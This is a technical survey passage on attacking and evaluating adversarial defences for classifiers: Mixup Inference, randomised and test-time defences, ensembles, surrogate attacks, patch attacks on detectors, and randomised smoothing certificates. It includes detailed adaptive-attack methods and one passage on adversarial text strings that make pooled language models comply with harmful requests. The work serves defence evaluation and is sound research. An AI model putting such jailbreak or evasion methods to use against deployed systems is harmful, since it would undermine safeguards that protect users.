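In *Mixup Inference*, Pang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the blending. On the network trained with interpolated adversarial training, MI-OL kept roughly 57% accuracy under this attack, compared with 63% under the oblivious attack. Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference as a warning, because an attacker who knows the defence should almost always do much better than one who doesn't. They also found that *Mixup Inference* described two different attacks. The main text averages the finished perturbations from several PGD attacks on the same image, whereas the appendix runs PGD once and averages the gradient over several blends. The released code used the method in the main text.

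### Averaging perturbations and averaging gradients

The two methods can change an image in opposite directions, even though they sound alike. Suppose MI blends the input with three images, A, B and C, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The first three rows of the table show how fast the loss on each blend rises as two of these values increase. For simplicity, these rates are constant.

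| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on blend A | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Gradient on blend B | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gradient on blend C | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Changes made by three separate attacks | +8, −8, −8 | +8, +8, −8 |
| Average of these changes | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| Average gradient | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Change made by following the average gradient | +8 | +8 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each separate attack moves each value by the full 8 levels, even if the value barely matters on that blend. Two of the three attacks lower the first value, and so does their average, although raising it increases the loss on blend A far more than lowering it does on B and C. The averaged perturbation reduces MI's mean loss by 0.36, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the image unchanged. Following the average gradient raises the loss by 2.67.

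Averaging separate attacks can also fail because real networks are not linear. One attack might fool the network by making a cat's ear lighter and another by making it darker, so averaging them would leave the ear unchanged. An attack that averages gradients at every step would settle on one of the two changes. Tramèr and colleagues add that if the separate attacks are all ineffective, their average is unlikely to be much better.

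### The attack through the blends

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the complete procedure at ε = 8/255, with 50 PGD steps of 1/255. At each step they drew new images, blended the input with them, ran the network and backpropagated through the blends to the input. They used as many blends per step as the defence does (15 for MI-OL), so the defence's own averaging made the gradient less noisy and they did not need to add EOT.

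The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for the network on its own and with MI-OL:

| Attack | Network alone | With MI-OL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 84.2% |
| Oblivious PGD, 200 steps | 42.5% | 63.3% |
| Original adaptive attack | not applicable | about 57% |
| PGD through the blends, 50 steps | not applicable | 43.9% |

Almost all of the claimed gain disappeared, leaving 1.4 points between 42.5% for the network alone and 43.9% with mixing. Even this overstates the gain, because the 42.5% comes from a 200-step attack. With 50 steps, Pang and colleagues measured 43.5% for the network alone, which reduces the gain to 0.4 points. Tramèr and colleagues thought more steps or repeated attempts would probably lower the 43.9% further, but they stopped there because each step runs the network on all 15 blends.

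The robustness from adversarial training survived because it comes from the network rather than the blending. A network trained with mixup alone lacks this protection, and its accuracy under PGD without MI is only about 3%. Tramèr and colleagues did not report an attack on MI with that network. They also did not test MI-PL or MI-Combined, because Pang and colleagues had advised them to test MI-OL.

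MI-OL still lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and multiplies the computation by 15. If attackers know the defence, even the larger gain of 1.4 points outweighs the loss in clean accuracy only when they alter more than 80% of the images. Against oblivious attackers, the threshold is 21%, so MI-OL could be worthwhile for someone who expects many attacks and can keep the defence secret.

No one appears to have published a stronger test of MI since 2020. The idea also seems to have led to few later defences that blend other images into the input. In their survey, Cao and colleagues still explain MI by its original rationale.

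### Random changes to the input

MI is one of many defences that randomly alter the input before classifying it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) studied why such defences fail in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They first took five random defences that earlier researchers had broken using EOT and attacked them without it. PGD with one random draw per step, but usually with more or smaller steps, still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. In one case, 200 gradient computations achieved what had previously taken 30,000. Because each of PGD's many steps uses a new random draw, the attack averages over the randomness even without EOT.

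EOT did help when the defence added a lot of noise. Against a network that classifies images with heavy random noise, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time. An attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, which needs the same amount of computation, succeeded 34.8% of the time.

More randomness therefore makes the attack harder, but it also makes the network less accurate. The usual remedy is to train the network on inputs altered in the same way, until the alterations no longer affect its answers. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection too, and illustrate the point with a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier answers according to the sign, and the attacker can move the number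 by ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1. The table works out their formulas for ε = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 for the added number:

| Classifier | Correct before the attack | Share of these that survive it | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Same, with the boundary refitted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
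| Same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. By that measure the defence helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as refitting and voting restore accuracy. They prove that the benefit also shrinks in a more general version of this setting. The last column is the product of the other two and corresponds to robust accuracy as defined earlier. It never exceeds the undefended classifier's value, so in this example the defence provides no protection at any stage. The defence pushes one class further from the boundary, where attacks seldom succeed, but leaves half of the other class misclassified before any attack.

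Experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen transformations to each image, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using up to six transformations. Training the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%.

Gao and colleagues did not apply this analysis to MI, but a similar dilemma arises for MI. A network that handled blends perfectly would be linear, and MI rarely corrects attacks on a linear network.

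Random processing can even interfere with adversarial training. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its adversarially trained version had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original attack, but 32% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 draws per step. The same network design reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in ME-Net's training was too weak to find the worst adversarial examples. MI avoids this problem because it adds its blending only after training.

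Gao and colleagues do see some uses for randomness. It hinders an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can submit only a few queries. It is also the basis of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can be used to prove a level of robustness.

### Removing the randomness

If random choices were what protected a network, fixing them in advance should make it easier to attack. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this on three defences by using the same noise for every image. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust to PGD once they combined five or more noisy copies. The versions of a second defence, which adds noise and then adjusts the image to look more like its training data, were nearly identical even with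 one copy. (Fixing the noise does forfeit the mathematical guarantee that randomised smoothing can give.)

The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of network used to generate images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal, since 67 is about three quarters of 88. But a second noise pattern can hardly make the network so much harder to fool, so the 16-point rise may mean that the attack worked poorly when the gradient changed, in which case both 83% and 88% are too high.

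A defence that alters its input at random gives the attacker a new chance with each query, as does an ensemble that draws a member at random. For randomised smoothing, Lucas and colleagues found that repeated submissions lowered accuracy below that of the fixed version, even with the usual 100 noisy copies. MI-OL has the same weakness because it draws new images for every query. Its designers could remove it by choosing 15 images per class in advance, and the results for smoothing suggest that this might reduce robustness only slightly.

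### Defences that adapt to each image

Some defences run an optimisation on every test image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network to it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. Five used networks that were already robust, as MI's best version does. The table compares their accuracy at ε = 8/255 with that of the same network without the defence:

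| What the defence does | Computing time | Reported | Re-tested | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to be stable | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Changes the image until a detector considers it clean | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
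| Changes the image using comparisons with other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

Four of the five defences made their network less robust, and the fifth made no difference. The fifth makes the network more confident in whatever class it already predicts, so it cannot correct a wrong prediction. It also flattens the loss, which weakens any attack that relies on gradients or scores. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, the apparent gain in robustness disappeared.

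The defence in the last row is the closest to MI because it also uses other images, though it compares them with the input instead of blending them in. Its designers had attacked only the network and then tested the resulting images on the defence. An attack on the complete defence, with 16 random draws per step, lowered its accuracy from 63.8% to 58.4%.

Some of the original results were too high because AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, so a transfer test from a robust network consists mostly of clean images. For the defence with the stable layer, such a test gave 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the altered images with the highest loss, including those that had not fooled the network alone, and measured 52.2%.

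The other four defences used networks with little or no robustness of their own. One, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model, kept 33.7% accuracy, down from a reported 69.7%. That is a real improvement on the undefended network's zero, but it takes 176 times the computation and is still less robust than ordinary adversarial training. The other three kept between 3.7% and 12.6% accuracy, one of them at the smaller budget of 2/255.

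A test-time defence may still add a little robustness. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) runs the network twice on each image. The first pass predicts the class from a slightly noisy copy. The second silences most of the neurons in a late layer, keeping mainly the 50 that matter most for that class. This is meant to stop an attack from shifting activity to neurons that support a wrong class.

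They counted an image as robust only if nine attacks all failed on it, including six built on the network alone. By this measure, the defence raised the robust accuracy of six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by 0.9 to 1.8 points and doubled the computation. Three of the older defences that Croce and colleagues had examined changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points in the same kind of test.

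The gain is small, and it is unclear why it depends on the noise. One network had a worst-case accuracy of 56.12%. Adding noise alone gave 56.14%, silencing neurons alone gave 56.12%, and doing both gave 57.88%. Without noise, an attack that fools the original network also fools the first pass, which then keeps the neurons for the wrong class. The noise may restore the correct class for images that the attack has pushed only just across the boundary, and an attack that pushed them further might remove part of the gain. AutoAttack alone would have wrongly suggested that silencing neurons without noise helps, since it gave 58.59% for that defence and 56.17% for the original network.

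### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) studies defences for the image-and-text network CLIP, including one based on interpolation. It crafts its PGD attacks against undefended CLIP, arguing that a real attacker could download the public model but would not know what the operator had added. This may be true of some attackers, but MI-OL's 63% relied on the same assumption.

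*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also uses transfer attacks to test SAFER, which combines predictions from several randomly altered views of an image. AutoAttack built the attacks on a separate model and reduced that model's accuracy to zero, but never had access to SAFER's gradients. The paper therefore limits its claims and calls an attacker who knows the defence an open challenge for methods of this kind.

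*ATAC* (2025) goes further in testing its own defence for CLIP, which compares augmented copies of an image and corrects the image if the copies drift in a consistent direction. The paper gives the attacker every detail, including the threshold that triggers the correction. One of its two attacks deliberately triggers the correction while raising the loss of the whole procedure, averaged over the random augmentations. This attack therefore targets the full defence at every step, unlike the original attack on MI.

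## What protection can diverse ensembles still give?

A white-box attacker can fool most diverse ensembles with perturbations no larger than the usual budget, unless the members are also adversarially trained. Diversity might still help against the many attackers who don have the model's weights, and in defences that come with a proof that no attack within a certain distance can succeed.

### Attackers who train their own copy

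An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model and hope that attacks on it transfer to the target. ADP ought to resist this well, since fewer attacks transferred between its members than between members of an ordinary ensemble. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested this kind of attack on ADP and eight other defences.

Their main attack trains the surrogate to imitate the target. The attacker takes some of the target's own training images, discards the labels and runs the images through the target, seeing only the predicted class. The attacker then trains the surrogate, a small convolutional network, on these predictions, moves each image a short way along the surrogate's gradient, adds the moved copies to the collection and repeats the labelling and training. The collection doubles each time, so over four rounds an attacker who starts with 500 images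 needs 4,000 labels, and one who starts with 50,000 needs 400,000. A simpler version of the attack trains the surrogate on the original labels and never queries the target.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under the momentum variant of PGD, the most damaging of the six attack methods run on the surrogate. The ADP ensemble has three ResNet-56s, and the undefended model is a single ResNet-56.

| Images the attacker starts with | Undefended network | ADP ensemble |
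|---|---|---|
| 50,000, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| 500 | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| 12,500 | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| 25,000 | 42.6% | 22.7% |
| 37,500 | 39.2% | 17.6% |
| 50,000 | 25.9% | 14.7% |

ADP gives no protection against the attacker who makes no queries, and it is less robust than an undefended network against all the others. Mahmood and colleagues describe it as slightly worse than the single network, but the gap reaches 21.6 points. They cannot explain the gap and find it odd, because ADP is more accurate on clean images. The gap appears only when the surrogate is trained on the target's answers, so the ensemble may be easier to copy, perhaps because averaging three networks smooths the boundaries between classes. An ordinary ensemble of three would show whether ADP or the averaging is responsible, but the comparison does not include one. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images,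 ADP and the single network did about equally well.

BUZz, a defence in the study that did much better, also uses several networks. Each network applies its own secret transformation to the image, and the system rejects the image unless all of them agree. Its largest version withstood 92.6% of the attacks in the last row of the table, but its clean accuracy was 17 points lower than the undefended network's. Mahmood and van Dijk helped to design BUZz, and their scoring counts every rejected attack as a success for the defence. Rejection also leaves the attacker with fewer labels to train on. Rejecting images when the networks disagree is more promising than averaging their predictions, at least while the transformations stay secret. Detectors based on disagreement can fail against white-box attackers, as He and colleagues had already shown.

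### Attacking several surrogates at once

Mahmood and colleagues used one surrogate for each attack. An attacker can train several surrogates and look for a perturbation that fools them all, which can work even if attacks on any single surrogate hardly transfer.

Suppose the attacker has K surrogates whose loss gradients are orthogonal and equally long, and each has a cosine of c with the target's gradient. By the first-order estimate given earlier, an attack on one surrogate raises the target's loss by a fraction c of what a white-box step of the same L2 size would achieve. The average of the K gradients has a cosine with the target's gradient of

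$$\frac{Kc}{\sqrt{K}} = c\sqrt{K}$$

With c = 0.3, one surrogate gives the attacker 30% of the white-box effect, four give 60% and nine give 90%. The surrogates' differences help the attacker because each one contributes a different part of the target's gradient. Nine surrogates with identical gradients would work no better than one.

Low transfer between pairs of models therefore does not limit how well a joint attack on several surrogates works against a model the attacker has never seen. The joint attack gains something unless the target's gradient is orthogonal to those of all the surrogates, which is unlikely when the models learn from the same data. The attacker can also train the surrogates with the defender's published method.

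Diverse ensembles can still do better than ordinary ones against attackers who don't have the model weights. GAL and LOTOS both did, and GAL did so even when the attacks used a whole ensemble of surrogate models. But an attacker could also train the surrogates on the target's outputs, which those attacks did not do, and combine several surrogates, which the attacks on ADP did not do.

### AdROD and detectors that change with every frame

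A defender can also try to keep the attacker from ever having the current model. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the cameras of self-driving cars. It aims to protect an object detector, a network that draws a labelled box around each object it finds. The attacker sticks a printed patch on a stop sign to make the detector miss the sign.

AdROD uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. For each video frame, it turns random noise into small changes to a standard detector's weights, producing ten different detectors. The same noise also determines how the pixels within each four-by-four block of a detector's input are shuffled. Each detector has learned to detect objects in images shuffled in its own way.

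On photographs of stop signs, a patch built for the undefended detector succeeded 72.8% of the time. Varying only the weights reduced this to 61.3%, varying only the scrambling to 49.8%, and varying both to 19.5%. Adversarial training on patched stop signs did about as well, at 19.0%, but it protected cars much less than AdROD did. Running ten detectors slowed processing on a small onboard computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. Wu and colleagues therefore also offer a faster mode that starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

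They did test AdROD against adaptive attackers, who knew everything except the random noise in use. At each step, the attacker averaged the loss over the undefended detector and either two or ten AdROD detectors. The table shows how often the resulting patches succeeded against the complete defence:

| What the attacker has | Two detectors per step | Ten detectors per step |
|---|---|---|
| Some weights that AdROD generated earlier | 24.1% | 18.4% |
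| The hypernetwork | 25.7% | 15.3% |
| Both | 24.5% | 16.9% |

Another attack also tried to make the detectors agree, because AdROD treats disagreement as a sign of an attack. None of its settings did better than 25.7%.

The right-hand column suggests that the optimisation was not working properly, whereas Wu and colleagues conclude that diversity makes patches harder to optimise. All three figures are below the 19.5% for the patch made without accounting for the defence, and an adaptive attacker could always have used that patch. Averaging over more detectors should also give a better gradient estimate, as it does with EOT. The patches made with ten detectors did poorly even against the undefended detector, which was part of the average. A good adaptive attack would therefore probably have a success rate above 25.7%.

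Keeping the noise secret may matter less than it seems. A printed patch cannot change from frame to frame, so the attacker needs one that works on most of the detectors AdROD might generate. Anyone with the hypernetwork can generate as many of these detectors as they like.

### How many attacks does it take to break a pool of models?

Diversity could also protect many separate systems from a single attack, even if each of them is easy to fool. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this. Take a pool of M models and one input, and choose what share of the pool the attacker wants to compromise, written 1 − δ. Then

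$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{k}{M}$$

where k is the smallest number of distinct altered inputs that together compromise at least that share. Each model counts if any one of the k inputs fools it. With 20 models and a target of 85%, the attacker has to compromise 17. If one altered image fools all 17, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is 1/20 = 0.05. If every model needs its own image, it is 17/20 = 0.85. If the attacker cannot reach the target at all, SAR is 1 by definition.

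Finding the smallest k exactly is too slow, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attack all the models together, set aside those that the attack fools, and repeat the attack on the rest. This may use more inputs than necessary, so it gives an upper estimate of SAR.

They first tried the measure on three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The classifiers in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. The middle pool also varied the training data and procedure, and the most diverse pool mixed convolutional networks with simpler ones as well. At ε = 0.05, the most diverse pool had a much higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR remained higher at larger values of ε.

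Diversity may not be the whole reason. An ε of 0.05 is only a sixth of the usual MNIST budget, so the attack may find no adversarial example for some models. Such models raise SAR, to as much as 1, even if the pool is not diverse. Convolutional networks may be harder to fool than the simple networks in the other pools.

A second MNIST experiment controls for this better. It used distillation, training all 20 models in the diverse pool further on digits labelled by a single teacher network. Attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, but it took noticeably fewer distinct attacks to compromise 85% of the pool because the models now shared more weaknesses.

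Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then repeated this with language models. Here the attacker adds a short string of text to a harmful request so that the model complies. The models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of distinct strings needed to compromise every model in a pool:

| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
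|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

(The paper's abstract and main results name Opus 4.6 as the teacher, while its introduction and appendix refer to models trained on outputs attributed to Opus 4.5.)

In a separate pool of ten small language models, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 lowered SAR by 15.0%, but it also lowered the average robustness of single models by 5.3%. A model that complies with the harmful request without any added text also counts as compromised, and the attacker needs no string for it. If distillation makes models refuse less often, the attacker needs fewer strings even if the models' remaining weaknesses are no more alike. The MNIST result is therefore clearer evidence that a shared teacher creates shared weaknesses.

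SAR describes models that different people run separately, not an ensemble that combines its members' answers. Suppose three companies each run one model, and each model needs a different image to fool it. An attacker with three images can fool all three companies. If one company combined the same models by majority vote, none of those images would work, because each fools only one model. The attacker would need a single image that fools at least two.

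### Randomised smoothing and its radius

A proof of robustness holds regardless of what the attacker knows, and randomised smoothing can provide one for large networks. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ independently to each colour value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the network gives the most common answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, use the standard theorem, which says that no change to the image with an L2 size below

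$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. It is 0.84 for p = 0.8 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. With σ = 0.25, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore raises the radius R from 0.21 to 0.32.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the image, which moves when the image moves. If the network labels 80% of the cloud "cat", the best case for the attacker is a flat boundary that separates those points from the other 20%. This boundary lies 0.84 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, a distance of 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.21. Moving the image that far puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary, so only half the points are still labelled "cat". With any other arrangement of the points, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

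Nobody can classify all possible noisy copies, so the method draws a large sample and calculates a lower limit for p that holds with high confidence. It gives no answer if this limit is one half or less. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies in a sample get the same label, the lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

These radii are small compared with the usual L-infinity budget, which allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR image. A radius of 0.32 covers changing every pixel value by only about 1.5 levels out of 255.

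### Why averaging networks enlarges the radius

The earlier argument from independent failures does not hold because an attacker can search for one perturbation that fools all the members. In randomised smoothing, p depends on random noise that the attacker does not choose, so averaging the members can raise p. By the theorem, any increase in p gives more protection against every attacker, including one who has all the weights.

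Horváth and colleagues work with the margin, the logit of the top class minus that of a rival. On noisy copies of one image, it varies around some average value. Averaging the logits of k similar networks leaves the expected margin unchanged but multiplies its variance by

$$\frac{1 + \zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

where ζ is the correlation between the networks' responses. If ζ = 0, the variance falls to 1/k of its original value, and if ζ = 1 it does not fall at all. A smaller variance means that fewer noisy copies end up on the wrong side of the boundary.

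Suppose a single network gives the right answer on 80% of noisy copies, there is only one rival class, the margin follows a bell curve, and ζ = 0.37. With σ = 0.25, averaging has this effect:

| Networks | Variance of the margin | p | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.35 |

Ten networks achieve most of the possible gain. Drawing more noisy copies for a single network can't provide this gain, because it only estimates the original 0.80 more accurately. Averaging also makes the wrong answer more common when the expected margin is negative, because it reduces the variance.

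Gradient diversity can lower ζ. For small noise, a network's margin changes by the dot product of its gradient with the noise. The correlation between two networks' changes then equals the cosine between their gradients, so orthogonal gradients give ζ = 0. But noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves a CIFAR image an L2 distance of about 14, much too far for the gradient at the original image to predict the change in margin. The networks' responses have to differ across the full range of noisy images, so a method that only separates gradients at the training images may do little to lower ζ.

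Horváth and colleagues found that networks of the same design, trained in the same way from different random seeds, differed enough without any special training for diversity. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of three to ten networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their best member's. Smoothing already runs a network thousands of times per image, and an ensemble multiplies that computation. To save time, the researchers use the whole ensemble only when the first few members disagree, and stop sampling early when a few noisy copies of the image are enough to prove a chosen radius. Stopping early cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55.

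### CEAR's guarantees and its attack tests

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) adds diversity to a smoothed ensemble by training five networks on noisy images, each with a different noise level drawn from within 50% of a base value. The networks learn from the softened probabilities of teacher networks instead of plain labels. One version of CEAR averages the five networks' probabilities, giving more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly and for which it can prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label.

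The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this version. SWEEN is an earlier weighted ensemble of smoothed networks.

| σ | Radius | One network | SWEEN | CEAR, equal noise levels | CEAR, varied noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 76% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 37% | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 22% | 30% | 31% | 36% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 42% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 11% | 16% | 15% | 20% |
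| 1.00 | 1.75 | 3% | 6% | 6% | 10% |

Most of the improvement at a radius of 0.50 comes from using an ensemble at all. Varying the noise levels adds two to five points at the larger radii but loses three at radius zero when σ = 0.25. Sadig and colleagues attribute the gain to greater diversity, but some of the networks trained on stronger noise than the base level, which could itself make them more reliable far from the original image.

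The last row covers the usual L-infinity budget, since 1.75 is just above 1.74. CEAR guarantees 10% accuracy there, compared with 3% for a single smoothed network. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard network whose proof was designed for that budget guarantees 32.24%, and its accuracy on unaltered images is similar.

CEAR's attack tests are much weaker evidence than its certificates. Sadig and colleagues attacked one member at a time with three of the four attacks in AutoAttack, leaving out the random search, and measured how often the resulting adversarial examples fooled the ensemble's members. At an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the success rate was 46.0% for CEAR, 60.1% for SWEEN and 96.6% for the single smoothed network. The comparison is unfair to the single network, because it was tested on examples built to fool that same network. For the ensembles, the figures mostly measure transfer between members,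 and an attack on all five together could succeed far more often.

Sadig and colleagues also add noise when classifying, partly to hide the gradients from the attacker. Hiding them can make gradient attacks look weaker than they are. The certificates don't depend on hidden gradients, but they apply only to particular settings. The CEAR ensemble in the attack tests has 81% clean accuracy, while the one that guarantees 10% accuracy at the usual budget has only 47% clean accuracy.

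## How can an evaluator tell whether such a defence works?

Few diverse ensembles come with certificates like CEAR's, so most of the evidence that they work comes from failed attacks. An evaluator has to show that these attacks failed because there were no adversarial examples to find, rather than because the attacks were weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contains a checklist of common errors for defences of every kind, but ensembles and randomised defences need some extra care.

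### Building the attack

Tramèr and colleagues start with an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and complicate it only if it fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose. The attack should cover every step between the image and the final answer, including any blending, random choices and voting, because an attack that omits one of these steps targets a different classifier.

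The attack's loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent even for a single network. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the network classifies the input correctly. If it gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, the loss is only 0.80 but the network misclassifies the input. A better measure is the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It is −0.10 in the first case and +0.10 in the second.

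For an ensemble that averages probabilities, the evaluator computes this difference on the average. For a majority vote, the evaluator counts the members that are wrong, and for a random draw, computes the chance of drawing a wrong member. Both quantities change in jumps, so the attack has to optimise a smooth substitute, but the evaluator should judge each altered image by the real quantity. More computing power can't make up for a bad substitute. For example, extra restarts made PGD on the expected loss weaker against the BAT ensemble.

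The evaluator then adds steps to the attack until the model's accuracy stops falling, since stopping too early accounted for most of ADP's apparent robustness. An attack can also converge on an image that doesn't fool the model, so it needs several starting points. With a randomised defence, the evaluator should score the chosen image on fresh random draws, because the attempt that looked best may only have had lucky ones.

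Gradient attacks tend to fail together, so a thorough test also includes attacks that use only the model's scores or its predicted label. Even these may not be enough against a random ensemble. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, very briefly, on adversarial examples. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, although a variant of BPDA fooled the same models almost every time. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, was partly effective.

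Boytsov and colleagues then picked one of three such models at random for each query, and Square Attack stopped working. Square Attack is a random search that keeps a change if the loss improves, and it probably failed because the loss now also depended on which model was picked. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of this kind with adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

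AutoAttack's version for random models contains only gradient attacks, so it leaves out Square Attack. If someone runs the standard version on a random model, AutoAttack prints a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. A model can be random by accident, because some networks switch off units at random during training and keep doing so if the evaluator forgets to take them out of training mode.

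If the defence is random, the evaluator uses EOT and increases the number of random draws until accuracy stops falling. If the voting rule makes the loss jagged, as CrossMax does, the evaluator can build the attack on a smoother version of the defence and try the resulting images on the real one. Any image within the budget that fools the real defence counts, however the evaluator found it. If the images don't fool it, the smoother version may have been a poor approximation.

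### Reading the result

Accuracy under attack should never rise as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. It should also fall to the level of guessing or below once the budget is large enough. An evaluator can therefore detect some broken attacks, such as the original one on error-correcting codes, by plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero.

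The evaluator should run an equally strong attack on the undefended model. If that model is an ordinary network, its accuracy at the usual budget should be close to zero, and a higher figure means the attack is too weak. If the undefended model is already robust, the comparison shows how much the defence adds, which for MI was at most 1.4 points.

Thorough attacks require a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps with up to 100 draws each against the self-ensemble, or up to 40,000 gradient computations per image, and they tested only 100 images. They report that its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 13.6%, plus or minus 1.4 points. But the 1.4 points are the variation between ten runs on the same images, and a different sample of 100 images could easily change the result by seven points. The estimate is precise enough to reject the original 48%, but not to rank two defences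 a few points apart.

Some designers deliberately make their defences slow to attack, as Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) did in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*. This may deter attackers, but it also means that evaluators can run fewer steps and draws in the time they have, so the accuracy they measure is more likely to be too high.

### Planting adversarial examples

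An attack that finds nothing is more convincing if it can find adversarial examples known to be there. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a unit test, a term programmers use for a small check of one part of a program. For each test image, the evaluator:

1. makes randomly altered copies, many of them well inside the budget and at least one exactly at its edge;
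2. runs all the copies through the defended network, minus its last layer;
3. trains a new last layer that puts the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another, and skips the image if the two don't separate perfectly;
4. runs the original attack on this new two-class network, starting from the unaltered image.

Every edge copy is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy. Adding more inner copies or moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge copies makes the test harder.

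Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. Others had already broken eleven of these, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. The original attack failed the test for eleven of the 13 defences. One attack found a planted example for only 4% of images, because part of the network kept adjusting itself while the attack ran. After they froze that part and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time. It also reduced the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

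When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the original attack against the multi-resolution self-ensemble, the attack passed only 60% of the time. The test was already two years old, so the defence's designers could have run it before publishing.

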